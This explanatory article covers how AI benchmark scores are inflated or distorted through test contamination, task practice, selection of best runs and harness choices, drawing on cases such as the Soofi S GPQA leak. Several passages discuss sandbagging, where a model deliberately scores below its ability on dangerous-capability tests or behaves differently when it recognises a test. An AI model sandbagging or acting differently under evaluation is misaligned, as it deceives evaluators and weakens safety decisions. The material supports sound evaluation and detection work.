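# Held-out and Reworded Test Sets for AI Models: How Developers Can Game an Evaluation and How to Detect It

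## What a test score is meant to show, and what can distort it

A held-out test set for an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a collection of questions or tasks that the model's developer has never seen. A reworded test set rephrases the questions of an existing test but keeps the same correct answers. Evaluators use both to check the scores that developers report on published tests, called benchmarks. A developer who can read a test in advance can raise a model's score without making the model much better at the work the test represents. This can also happen by accident. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by using the answer key. An examiner cannot tell them apart from the mark alone.

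Benchmarks are still widely used. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes them as a common measurement instrument that may be particularly useful where time, expertise or money is short. It adds that consistent practices for making such evaluations valid and reproducible are "only beginning to emerge".

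### How a developer makes a model and an evaluator tests it

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers build it in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the program on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This stage doesn't require anyone to write questions and answers.

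Post-training then turns the result into a system that follows instructions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes the standard sequence. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, trains a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on an international scientific review, developers also use post-training to refine a model for specific tasks, and capability gains increasingly come from this stage.

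A test consists of items, each a question or task with a rule for marking the answer. The harness is the software that presents the items, gives the model its tools (such as a calculator or web browser) and scores the answers. Small choices in the harness, such as the wording of the instructions or the number of attempts, can change the score. Elicitation is prompting, tooling or training meant to bring out a model's full ability on a test, and evaluators differ in how much of it they do. Angulo and colleagues therefore treat a score as a joint property of the model, the harness, the amount of elicitation, the items sampled and the model's earlier exposure to those items, but developers usually publish only the model's name and the score.

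An old rule in machine learning is to keep training and testing separate. Researchers split the data in two, use the training part however they like, and rank models on the test part. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that this rule is now hard to enforce because language models train on so much web text that the person running a test neither knows nor controls what a model has already read. Many test items are on the web too. A public set consists of test items that anyone, including the developer, can read. A hidden set consists of items kept from the developer, whether or not the rest of the test is published.

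### Why a few hundred items can stand for thousands of tasks

A hospital that is considering a model for clinical questions has no interest in the 300 questions of some particular test. Its managers want to know how the model will do on the questions their own staff will put to it next year. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the assumption that permits the step from one to the other. The evaluator supposes that the items came at random from an unseen, infinitely large population of similar questions. Write *s* for the share of *n* items that the model answers correctly, and μ for the share it would answer correctly across the whole population. Then *s* is an estimate of μ, and when every answer is simply right or wrong its standard error is

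√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

If a model scores 86% on 300 items, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 90%. Using four times as many items would halve the standard error.

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed items of a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider uncertainty intervals because they account for chance in which items were included in the test. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most people who quote a score mean generalized accuracy, though they seldom say so.

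The general claim needs a fair sample, so the items must resemble the wider class in content and difficulty, and they must have played no part in making the model. The sample average approaches μ only if the model has no closer connection to these 300 items than to the thousands of others in the class. If a developer has trained on the items, the average approaches a number above μ. A longer test would not correct this, because with 10,000 leaked items the standard error would shrink to about a third of a point, but the average would still center on the wrong value. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) formalizes this distinction as the gap between a model's expected score on the test's own distribution of questions and its expected score on an idealized distribution that excludes contamination as far as possible.

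Even when a test's questions are a fair sample of their type, questions of that type may not measure the ability the test claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses a term from psychology, construct validity, for whether a test measures what it is intended to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an ability such as reasoning as a construct, which can't be measured directly the way a person's height can. Keeping the questions secret or rewording them does little to improve a test's construct validity.

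### Two motives, and a good many accidents

High test scores help companies sell their models. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems observes that heads of technology companies now quote their MMLU results to shareholders. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with 14,042 college-level questions. Buyers also act on such scores, and Angulo and colleagues point out that claims of this kind already inform decisions about patients, defendants and applicants.

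A developer can benefit from a low score when a test measures dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A high score can oblige the developer to add safeguards, limit access or delay a release. Companies have added safeguards after tests could not rule out that their models would help with biological weapons, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP. The same company can want a high score in programming, which attracts customers, and a low score in breaking into systems, even though that skill draws on programming.

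Sandbagging is deliberately scoring below real ability. Either the developer or the model may cause it. A model could plausibly do so because some models can now tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly, as the AAP press release also notes.

A test score can also be distorted without anyone intending it. Contamination is the presence in training data of test items or equivalent text, whether by intent or by accident. *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how people copy public test items into code repositories, forums and derived datasets within months of release, and the next collection of web text then includes them. Tests behind access controls leak too, for instance through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. An engineer who compares several mixtures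 of training data by their effect on a well-known benchmark and keeps the best one also fits the model to that benchmark, even if she copies no test items.

Low scores can also have innocent causes. A badly written prompt or a low limit on attempts can hide a model's ability, so Angulo and colleagues read a bare claim that a model cannot do something as a statement about the limits of the test harness. When judging a score, it is usually more useful to ask what could have distorted it than whether somebody cheated.

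### A score of 86, taken apart

Suppose a hypothetical developer reports 86% on a public set of 300 items. Of those 86 percentage points, 74 reflect skill, 5 are exposure gain, 4 come from task practice and 3 are selection gain.

Selection gain is the part of a score that comes from reporting the best of several models, settings or runs. Suppose a developer builds ten equally good versions of a model, and their scores are normally distributed around 83 with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations, or 3 points, above the mean, so the developer reports about 86 even though each version's expected score is 83. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the effect with a well-known cartoon in which scientists test many colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and eventually find one that passes the conventional threshold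 for significance.

Exposure gain is the part of a score that comes from training on the test's own items or their equivalents. A modest exposure gain is poor evidence that the leak was small, because a memorized answer adds nothing when the model would have been right anyway. Suppose a model has memorized 68 items on a 300-item test and can solve 78% of such items unaided. It would have solved about 53 of the 68 without help, so a leak of nearly a quarter of the test adds only 15 correct answers, or 5 points.

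Task practice is training on the type of question a test contains, but not on the test's own questions. For example, a developer who expects a test of school math word problems can train on hundreds of thousands of other word problems. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They object that it distorts comparisons, because a model with more practice can outrank a better one with less. Whether the 4 points count as distortion depends on what the score is used to claim. They are as good as skill for a buyer whose own work consists of exactly such questions, but not for someone who reads the score as evidence of mathematical reasoning in general.

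The remaining 74 points are what the model would score on average on fresh items with no special preparation for this kind of test. Written out in general, with a term for sandbagging that is zero in this example:

reported score = skill + exposure gain + task practice + selection gain − sandbagging ± chance

Treating the score as a sum of separate parts is a simplification. Practice can't improve a model's result on an item it has already memorized, so the size of each part depends somewhat on the order in which an evaluator removes them. The evaluator can't read the parts from the reported score and has to estimate them by changing one condition of the test and measuring how much the score changes.

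### Which defence removes which part

Besides using the hidden set, an evaluator can change those conditions in several ways. A matched replacement is a new test written to match an existing public one in content and difficulty. A reworded item is phrased differently but has the same correct answer. An altered item has different numbers, facts or structure, so that the answer or the method changes. A fixed test protocol specifies in advance which model the evaluator will test, the harness and settings, the number of runs, and how to combine the runs into one figure. To correct for task practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give every model under comparison the same extra training on the type of task before testing it.

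| Defence | Exposure gain | Task practice | Selection gain | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden set | Removes it while the items stay secret | No | Only if the developer gets a single try | No |
| Matched replacement | Removes it until the new items leak | No | Only if the developer gets a single try | No |
| Reworded items | Removes some | No | No | No |
| Altered items | Removes the gain from memorized answers, less of that from memorized methods | Some, where practice fitted one narrow pattern | No | No |
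| Fixed test protocol | No | No | Removes it, if in force before the first run | No |
| Same extra training for every model | No | Evens it out between models | No | Not its purpose |

In the illustrative case, a hidden test set would lower the score from 86 to 81 if the developer could still enter all ten versions and publish the best result. A fixed protocol on the public set would lower it to 83. Using both would lower it to 78, which still includes the 4 points from task practice. Equal extra training would give the competing models the practice they had missed, so the ranking would no longer reflect who had prepared most, but it would not lower the 78 to 74.

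When the protocol takes effect matters more than how detailed it is. A developer might choose the best of ten versions by their scores on the public set, and the evaluator might then run that version once on the same items under strict rules. The new score would still include some of the gain from selection, because the chosen version may have been lucky on those items. To avoid this, either the protocol has to cover the choice of version, or the final score has to come from items that weren't used to choose it.

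Scores can also be inflated on a test whose items are kept secret. NIST runs an evaluation programme in which developers volunteer their models for testing on unreleased data in a sequestered environment, which keeps the items out of training. Angulo and colleagues argue that withholding items prevents only the inflation that comes from training on them. They give the example of a private clinical genomics test whose questions were written from published case reports. The questions never leaked, but the reports were on the web, and a model that has read them can recall the answers. A model with web access may also look up answers during the test. Stopping this requires isolating the model from the network and reading the records of each run, since keeping the items secret does not help once a copy is online.

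Hidden, reworded and replacement items do not reveal sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. They remove an advantage that the model had on familiar items, so the evaluator looks for a drop in score. A model set to fail questions about pathogens will fail new questions about them too. Its scores on the public and hidden sets will be similar, and an evaluator who checks only for inflation will take this as a sign of an honest result.

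## How a developer can raise a score without raising the skill

Developers can raise a score in ways that range from fraud to ordinary engineering, and how objectionable a method is does not reliably predict how much it raises the score. Few people would defend knowingly training a model on a test's exact questions, but almost nobody would object to letting it write longer answers because the old limit cut solutions short. Training on reworded or translated test items, on synthetic data modelled on test items, or on the same type of question falls between these two.

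### Training on the exact items

The crudest way to raise a score is to put the test's questions and answers into the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a case in Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers publish its training data. One late stage of training rewards the model for correct answers. The data for that stage contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since fixed the error.

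Finding a leak does not show how many points it added to a score. To measure that, researchers have to leak a test on purpose, in known amounts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, did this with MATH, a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems with worked solutions. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on text mixed with 0, 1, 3, 10, 32 and so on up to 3,162 copies of the test. They trained each model on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. MATH is about 1.4 million tokens long, so one copy made up roughly 0.2% of the smallest model's training text and 0.02% of the largest model's. Earlier researchers had saved money by leaking different parts of a test into one model,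 each part a different number of times. Schaeffer and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies. This gives a cleaner comparison, but with only one model per combination, they could not measure how much results would vary between repeat runs.

One measurement is the share of problems for which the model writes a correct final answer. The other is the loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the tokens of the reference solution. The loss can fall long before the model can write out the whole solution.

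Up to 10 copies left the share of correct answers near its uncontaminated level, which for models this small is close to zero. At about 100 copies it jumped to the ceiling. A single copy therefore had no visible effect on the kind of score a developer reports, but its effect on the loss was large. For each dose, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the usual curve that relates loss to computation:

L = E + A · C^(−α)

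Here *C* is the computation spent on pretraining, and *E*, *A* and α are constants estimated from the models. The second term shrinks towards zero as *C* grows, so *E* is the loss that would remain after unlimited computation on that mixture of text. Without any copies of the test, *E* was 3.594. Almost every model trained on even one copy reached a lower loss than that. If the curve holds indefinitely, one copy of the test lowered the loss more than any amount of clean text could have. That is a large assumption, because the estimate of 3.594 comes from five small models whose sizes differ only tenfold. The finding also conflicts with an earlier claim, cited by Schaeffer and colleagues, that models do not really memorize a passage word for word after seeing it once.

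Later training can undo some of the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues trained more models on up to 16 times as much fresh text. The extra text lowered the loss on MATH for models trained on few copies of the test. It raised the loss for models trained on many, because the copies became a smaller share of the training text. The number of copies at which extra text began to raise the loss fell from 32 for the 34-million-parameter models to one for the 93-million-parameter models. The researchers also fine-tuned their models (trained them further on a small, chosen set of examples) on the separate practice problems that come with MATH. This lowered the loss on the test for models with fewer than 10 copies and raised it for models with more. Even the contaminated models learned something from the practice problems, since fine-tuning lowered the loss on MATH problems with changed numbers in 14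 of 17 conditions. But the models with more copies were losing their memorized solutions faster than they were getting better at mathematics. A leak near the end of training should therefore raise a score more than the same leak near the beginning.

When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the test problems or changed their numbers, accuracy fell back to the uncontaminated level regardless of the dose. They conclude that the whole gain was memorization. This result was almost inevitable with their models, because a model with 344 million parameters solves practically no competition problems and so has no ability for the leaked solutions to improve. Larger models can learn more from a leaked item than its answer, and experiments on models about 20 times this size gave a different result.

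### Reworded and translated items: the case of Soofi S

A reworded copy of a test question gives the model the same content as the original but gets past any filter that looks for matching strings of words. This happened with Soofi S, a German and English language model that a consortium of German research institutes and companies released in July 2026. The revised version of its technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), describes what went wrong.

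The developers first trained Soofi S on about 20 trillion tokens of varied text. In the annealing phase that followed, they gradually made each adjustment to the model smaller and trained it on their best material. This material included QA-base, a dataset of paraphrased training splits from 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. A training split is the part of a benchmark that developers are allowed to train on. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the aim was to teach the model test formats. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the annealing data. Droste and colleagues compare it to material that the developers of Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 include, and it would have been unremarkable if used as planned.

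One of the 25 benchmarks was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with no training split. Its publishers released the entire test as one block, which Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, labels "train" by default. The software that assembled QA-base chose material by label, so it included the GPQA test questions, among them the GPQA-Diamond subset that developers usually report scores on. It paraphrased the questions in English and added machine-translated German versions.

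The score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 32.3 to 43.4 during the annealing phase. The team was monitoring its benchmark scores and saw nothing odd, because the rise was gradual and other scores were climbing too. In the same period, HumanEval, a programming test, rose by 18.3 points, and the science and mathematics part of MMLU rose by 9.0. The team had shuffled all of the annealing data evenly, so the model saw the leaked items a few at a time throughout the phase, and the score never jumped suddenly.

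In the first version of the report, Droste and colleagues presented Soofi S's GPQA-Diamond score as a strength. The model scored 9.6 points higher than Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, and 10.1 points higher than the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They attributed the score to the emphasis on reasoning in the annealing phase and the large amount of science material. GPQA-Diamond was also one of five components in the overall index at the front of the report.

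That explanation was plausible, and the leak may not account for the whole rise. Measuring its share would require a second annealing run without the leaked items, but scores on similar tests give a hint. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control test from the same field alongside each test of interest. Soofi S beat Nemotron 3 Nano by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, but by only 1.1 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and 1.2 on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions. Better science training might show up first on GPQA because it is harder, but the difference between these leads would have been a good reason to check the data.

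Shortly after the release, people outside the project read through the published QA-base dataset, recognized the GPQA items and told the team, which checked its software and confirmed the leak. A full audit found that test items from TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks had entered in the same way. Droste and colleagues had not reported scores on any of these, but they named them so that nobody would later mistake a high score for ability. They removed GPQA from their results, published a corrected dataset, and replaced selection by label with a list, checked for each dataset, of the parts that are safe to use. They also now search their training data for runs of words that occur in the tests. The list addresses the cause of the leak. The search would probably miss many paraphrases, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that filters of this kind catch only a small share of items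 that match a test in meaning.

The correction changed the size of the leads that Soofi S had claimed.

| Comparison | Lead in the first version | Lead in the revised version |
|---|---|---|
| English average, over Olmo 3 32B | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| German average, over Apertus 70B | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| English average, over Nemotron 3 Nano | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| German average, over Nemotron 3 Nano | 4.2 | 4.6 |

The models kept the same order in these comparisons. Only part of the change comes from GPQA, because the revised averages also leave out a group of tests that the first version called "held-out".

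Some press accounts reported that the consortium had withdrawn those held-out tests, and others that withheld test data had confirmed its results. Both are right, because they concern different tests. In the first version of the report, Droste and colleagues used "held-out" for benchmarks, including GPQA, that they had not consulted while choosing between training recipes. Such tests guard against selection gain, but the items were public and nothing kept them out of the training data. The revised report withdraws all of these benchmarks, along with a claimed lead over other fully open models of 8.3 points in English and 5.6 in German. In an update of July 24, The Decoder reports that Ellamind, a company in the consortium, confirmed the results by testing Soofi S on Ellamind's own unpublished data, which the model was guaranteed not to have seen. That data is a hidden set in the proper sense.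 But several of the Soofi S report's authors work at Ellamind, and The Decoder gives no scores and no number of items, so an outsider can put only limited weight on the confirmation.

Nicolas Flores-Herr of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, one of the project's advisors, told the press the incident shows the value of openness, since outsiders could find the leak only because the data were public. A company that keeps its training data secret could make the same mistake with the same label and publish 43.4, and no one could object. Spiesberger and colleagues similarly warn readers not to assume that Olmo 3's contamination is unusual, because that assumption would punish developers who let others inspect their data.

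### Synthetic data modelled on the test

Developers now have language models write much of their training data. A common method is to give a model a few seed examples and ask for many more of the same kind. This produces practice material if the seeds come from a benchmark's training split, but if they come from the test, it produces many near-equivalents of test items that share little of their wording. It may be hard to tell from the finished dataset alone which seeds were used. Equivalents also appear without seeds, because people keep inventing the same exercises.

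Spiesberger and colleagues call such items semantic duplicates. A training item counts as one if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. For example, MBPP, a test of short Python exercises, includes a task to flatten a nested list, and they found a function in Olmo's training data that does the same job with different code and different names. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining text, comparing passages by meaning and having a language model judge the closest matches. Every item in MBPP had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the items drawn from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. No single filter they tried, including those that large developers have described in public, would have removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

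The true numbers are probably higher, since 99% of the pretraining text was not searched. But the 100% figure for MBPP reflects how common its exercises are as well as how much has leaked. Any introductory programming course covers nested lists, for example. Thousands of teachers have independently set exercises like these, so any large collection of text will contain duplicates, and a model that has learned from them has learned something programmers use. The CodeForces result supports this explanation, because easier contest problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

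Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether semantic duplicates raise scores, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. They split each of three tests into halves, fine-tuned the model on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. They also gave it a control test from a related field. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote the worked solutions for the training examples. MuSR, the test with the clearest result, requires several steps of reasoning about a story.

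| Test and extra training | Half it trained on (%) | Unseen half (%) | Control test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, three kinds of semantic duplicate | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
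| MBPP, none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Training on half of MuSR raised the score by about 20 points on both the trained half and the unseen half, and exact copies worked no better than rewritten stories. Training on texts that merely resembled MuSR items in subject barely changed the score. Memorized answers can't explain a gain on items the model never saw. The model had learned how MuSR's puzzles work, so nearly all of the gain is task practice in the sense used here, and very little is exposure gain. An evaluator who had published half of MuSR and kept the other half secret would have found matching scores on the two halves and might have concluded that the model hadn't trained on the test. By contrast, training on exact copies of MBPP items raised the score by 16.6 points on the trained half and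 only 2.4 on the unseen half, as expected from memorization.

ZebraLogic was an exception. Paraphrases hardly helped, and one heavier kind of rewriting lowered the score on both halves by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that this rewriting changed the puzzles and their solutions too much. The leak in Olmo 3's own training data had also already exposed it to about half of the test, so the "unseen" half was not really unseen.

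Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the gain reaches other items of the same test but not related tests. The evidence that it doesn't reach related tests is the weaker part. The control for MuSR was True Detective, a set of mystery stories that may have been too hard to show a modest improvement, since Olmo 3 scored 28% when random guessing gives about 24%. The control for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Only MBPP had a closely related control, HumanEval, and training on semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points. That one result suggests that training on equivalents of test items can build some real skill. The worked solutions from the stronger model may also have contributed, since a better teacher model produced larger gains on MuSR.

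Training on duplicates of half a test is heavy contamination, so a further experiment used a more realistic amount. From the MBPP search, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with semantic duplicates of MuSR items, four for each of the 125 items in one half. After ten passes through this data, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on the unseen half than the same model trained on clean data. The gap was 9.9 points for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5, two generations of a Chinese model family. An earlier version of the study, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), gives 13 to 19 points in its abstract and 10 to 11 in its body. The latest version gives 10 to 11 in both places, so that is the figure to use.

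The Olmo 3 result is the weakest of the three. Halfway through training, the clean and contaminated models scored the same on the unseen half, and part of the final gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The amount of contamination is also less realistic than it sounds. The rate of 4 in 10,000 comes from Python exercises, which are common, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues found nothing like a MuSR item in the Olmo data they searched. Because they duplicated 125 items at once, a single kind of puzzle made up 5% of the training set, which few developers would end up with by accident. The experiment shows that a fairly small amount of test-like material can inflate a score on items the model has never seen, but not how many points to subtract from a typical published result.

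### Practice on the type of question

Task practice needs no test items, and it can have a large effect on comparisons between models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted accuracy on MMLU against the computation spent on pretraining each model. Newer models seemed to get more accuracy out of the same computation. When the researchers adjusted for training on the test task, the difference disappeared, which suggests that the newer models' advantage on MMLU came from better preparation rather than better use of computation. Before the adjustment, high accuracy also seemed to be an emergent ability, one that appears only once a model is large enough. Afterwards, accuracy began to rise at much smaller sizes, apparently because the unfamiliar format had kept small models from using knowledge they already had.

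This work first appeared in 2024, so even its newer models are now old. Developers have since made such practice a normal part of pretraining. In the annealing phase of Soofi S, 8.5% of the data paired an instruction with a good response and another 11.8% was reasoning material, compared with only 0.05% from QA-base. Droste and colleagues say such examples strengthen the model's step-by-step reasoning before post-training begins.

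People disagree about whether this is legitimate. Benchmark creators publish training splits for people to use. If a model loses points on a chemistry test because it doesn't answer with a single letter as required, its score is a poor measure of its knowledge of chemistry, and practice with the format removes that problem. A broader defence, which Spiesberger and colleagues call a fundamental objection to their own project, is that developers may no longer need models that cope with unfamiliar problems. They could try to include every common task in the training data, and if they succeed, users will get good answers even though the model's skill is shallow.

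Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as valid and make two replies. First, developers who do this should say so, because they have given up the separation of training and test material that people usually assume when they read a score. Second, a model that fills the gaps between familiar examples very well may still not be equivalent in practice to one that can handle something new. The second reply is stronger, though its importance depends on what users need. A company that wants to sort standard customer emails will rarely need the model to handle anything unlike its training examples, while a laboratory that wants help with an unsolved problem will need this from the start.

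Comparing models' scores is harder to defend than training them on test-like exercises, because unequal practice distorts the comparison. Soofi S and Nemotron 3 Nano may be an example. Soofi S scores 1.6 points higher on HumanEval and 2.7 points higher on MBPP, two well-known programming tests, but 7.1 points lower on LBPP, a programming test that Droste and colleagues describe as contamination-aware. Heavier practice on familiar kinds of exercise would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between the two training mixes. Soofi S also beats two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Ministral 3 14B, on LBPP. Readers can at least investigate the cause because the Soofi S team has listed its training sources, which most commercial developers don't do.

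### Choosing a favourable harness

A developer can also raise a score by changing how the test is run, without changing the model. Droste and colleagues found an extreme example by accident. In their first run of Minerva-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the test harness stopped each answer at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens. This cut off models that reasoned at length before they reached a final answer. Soofi S scored 9.8 and Nemotron 3 Nano scored 5.6. When Droste and colleagues removed the blank-line rule and raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the scores rose to 79.4 and 64.0.

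The low scores were plainly wrong, and the team gave every model the corrected settings. But the fix widened Soofi S's lead over Nemotron 3 Nano from about 4 points to about 15. A less careful developer might investigate only the settings that hurt its own model, and could then publish an unfair comparison even though every number came from a real run.

Marking software can also make errors. Schaeffer and colleagues fed the official MATH solutions into the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used free program from the research group EleutherAI, and it marked only about 70% of them as correct. They worked with its developers to fix the fault, and they caution that scores recorded before August 23, 2025 on one version of the test may be wrong. Anyone who compares an older model's score from before the fix with a newer model's score from after it may mistake the change in marking for an improvement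 in the model.

Harnesses differ most on tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program. For these tasks, the harness includes agent software, which lets the model open files, run commands and try again after a failure. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own model tests, found that changing only the agent software shifted scores on one coding test by 11 to 15 points. If two models were tested with different agent software, a lead smaller than that can disappear when both use the same software.

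Some settings, such as temperature, also affect how much a leak raises the score. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A single wrong token can derail a solution the model has only memorized, and longer solutions offer more chances for such an error. Temperatures up to about 0.56 made little difference. A developer who tests at zero, which is common and sensible for other reasons, therefore keeps the full benefit of any memorized solutions. The models in this study were very small and had almost no mathematical ability. The effect could be much weaker in a capable model, which can often recover from a bad step by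 reasoning.

With web search switched on, a model may find the test's answers online while taking it. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a distinct form of contamination. A developer can also try many settings and report the best result, which adds selection gain to any gain from the harness.

There are legitimate reasons to test a model with a good harness. A safety evaluator who used a poor one could miss a dangerous ability, and customers who will use the model with the same agent software want to know how the two perform together. But the comparison is misleading when a developer tunes the harness for its own model, takes its rivals' scores from runs on standard settings and attributes the whole difference to the model.

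## Holding items back: how many, from where, and who keeps them

How much an evaluator can learn by comparing a model's scores on a public and a hidden set depends on where the hidden items come from, how closely they are guarded, how many there are and who keeps them. These decisions are usually made before any model is tested, and some are hard to revise because nobody can take an item back once it is on the web.

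### One pool or two

A team that has written 1,000 items can shuffle them, publish 500 and keep the other 500 hidden, or it can publish all 1,000 and write 500 more for the hidden set. Writing new items gives users a larger public set, and it is the only option for a team that has already published its test.

The advantage of shuffling is that every item has the same chance of ending up on either side. Hard questions, ambiguous questions and questions with a wrong answer key fall into both sets in about the same proportions, so a model that has seen neither set has the same expected score on both. A second round of writing offers no such guarantee. The authors may have become better at writing hard questions, or they may avoid the kinds of question that current models find easy. The gap between the two scores then contains an extra term:

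public score − hidden score = exposure gain + selection gain + difference in difficulty ± chance

The formula includes selection gain because developers usually choose between versions of a model by their scores on the public set. It leaves out task practice because that raises both scores by roughly the same amount, as when training on one half of MuSR also raised scores on the other half. An evaluator can compare the two scores directly only if the split is random, because only then is the difference in difficulty zero on average. The team should randomly assign related items as a group. If ten questions share a passage or come from one template, all ten belong in the same set, or the published questions will reveal the held-out ones.

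The original version of ARC-AGI did not split its 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 private ones at random. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that the public tasks have generally turned out easier than the private ones, which makes the scores hard to interpret. A survey of the field, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), found that scores drop by 10 to 20% between public and private tasks, and treats the drop as a sign of poor generalization. On the original version, some of the drop must come from the private tasks being harder, but nobody can say how much. Only 13 of the 66 papers in the survey reported both scores, so the typical drop could be larger or smaller than in these 13.

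For the second version, Chollet and colleagues measured difficulty before they divided the tasks. They paid 407 people to attempt candidate tasks in person, with a $5 bonus for each correct one, and calculated what share of them solved each task. They then sorted the tasks into public, semi-private and private sets whose average human accuracy differed by no more than 1 percentage point. The sets match much better than before, but the split is still not random. New tasks went mainly to the private sets, while tasks that were already public had to stay public, so the sets may differ in ways that affect models but not people. The 1-point figure is also imprecise, because only 2 to 10 people attempted each task in the final sets.

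In the third version, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, deliberately gave up comparability between the public and hidden games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 25 are public and 110 are hidden. The hidden games are much harder and use many mechanics that the public ones don't. The foundation excludes scores on the public games from its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores mean, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves.

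In exchange, a developer who studies the public games learns less about the hidden ones. In a related test, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% unaided and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

To measure how far a developer has inflated a score, an evaluator needs to split the items at random into public and hidden sets. A hidden set that differs from anything public may be better for testing how a model handles unfamiliar problems, but the gap between the public and hidden scores is then no evidence of inflation. With enough items, the evaluator can do both by splitting one pool at random and writing another set that is deliberately different.

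### How secret the items need to be

A hidden item can leak from any computer it passes through. Most commercial models run on their developer's servers, so an outsider testing one has to send the items there through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. ARC Prize therefore uses three levels of secrecy.

| Level | Who can get at the tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Practice and demonstration |
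| Semi-private | The keeper, and the servers of companies whose models it tests | Scores of commercial models; running scores during a contest |
| Private | The keeper and very few partners | Final contest scores |

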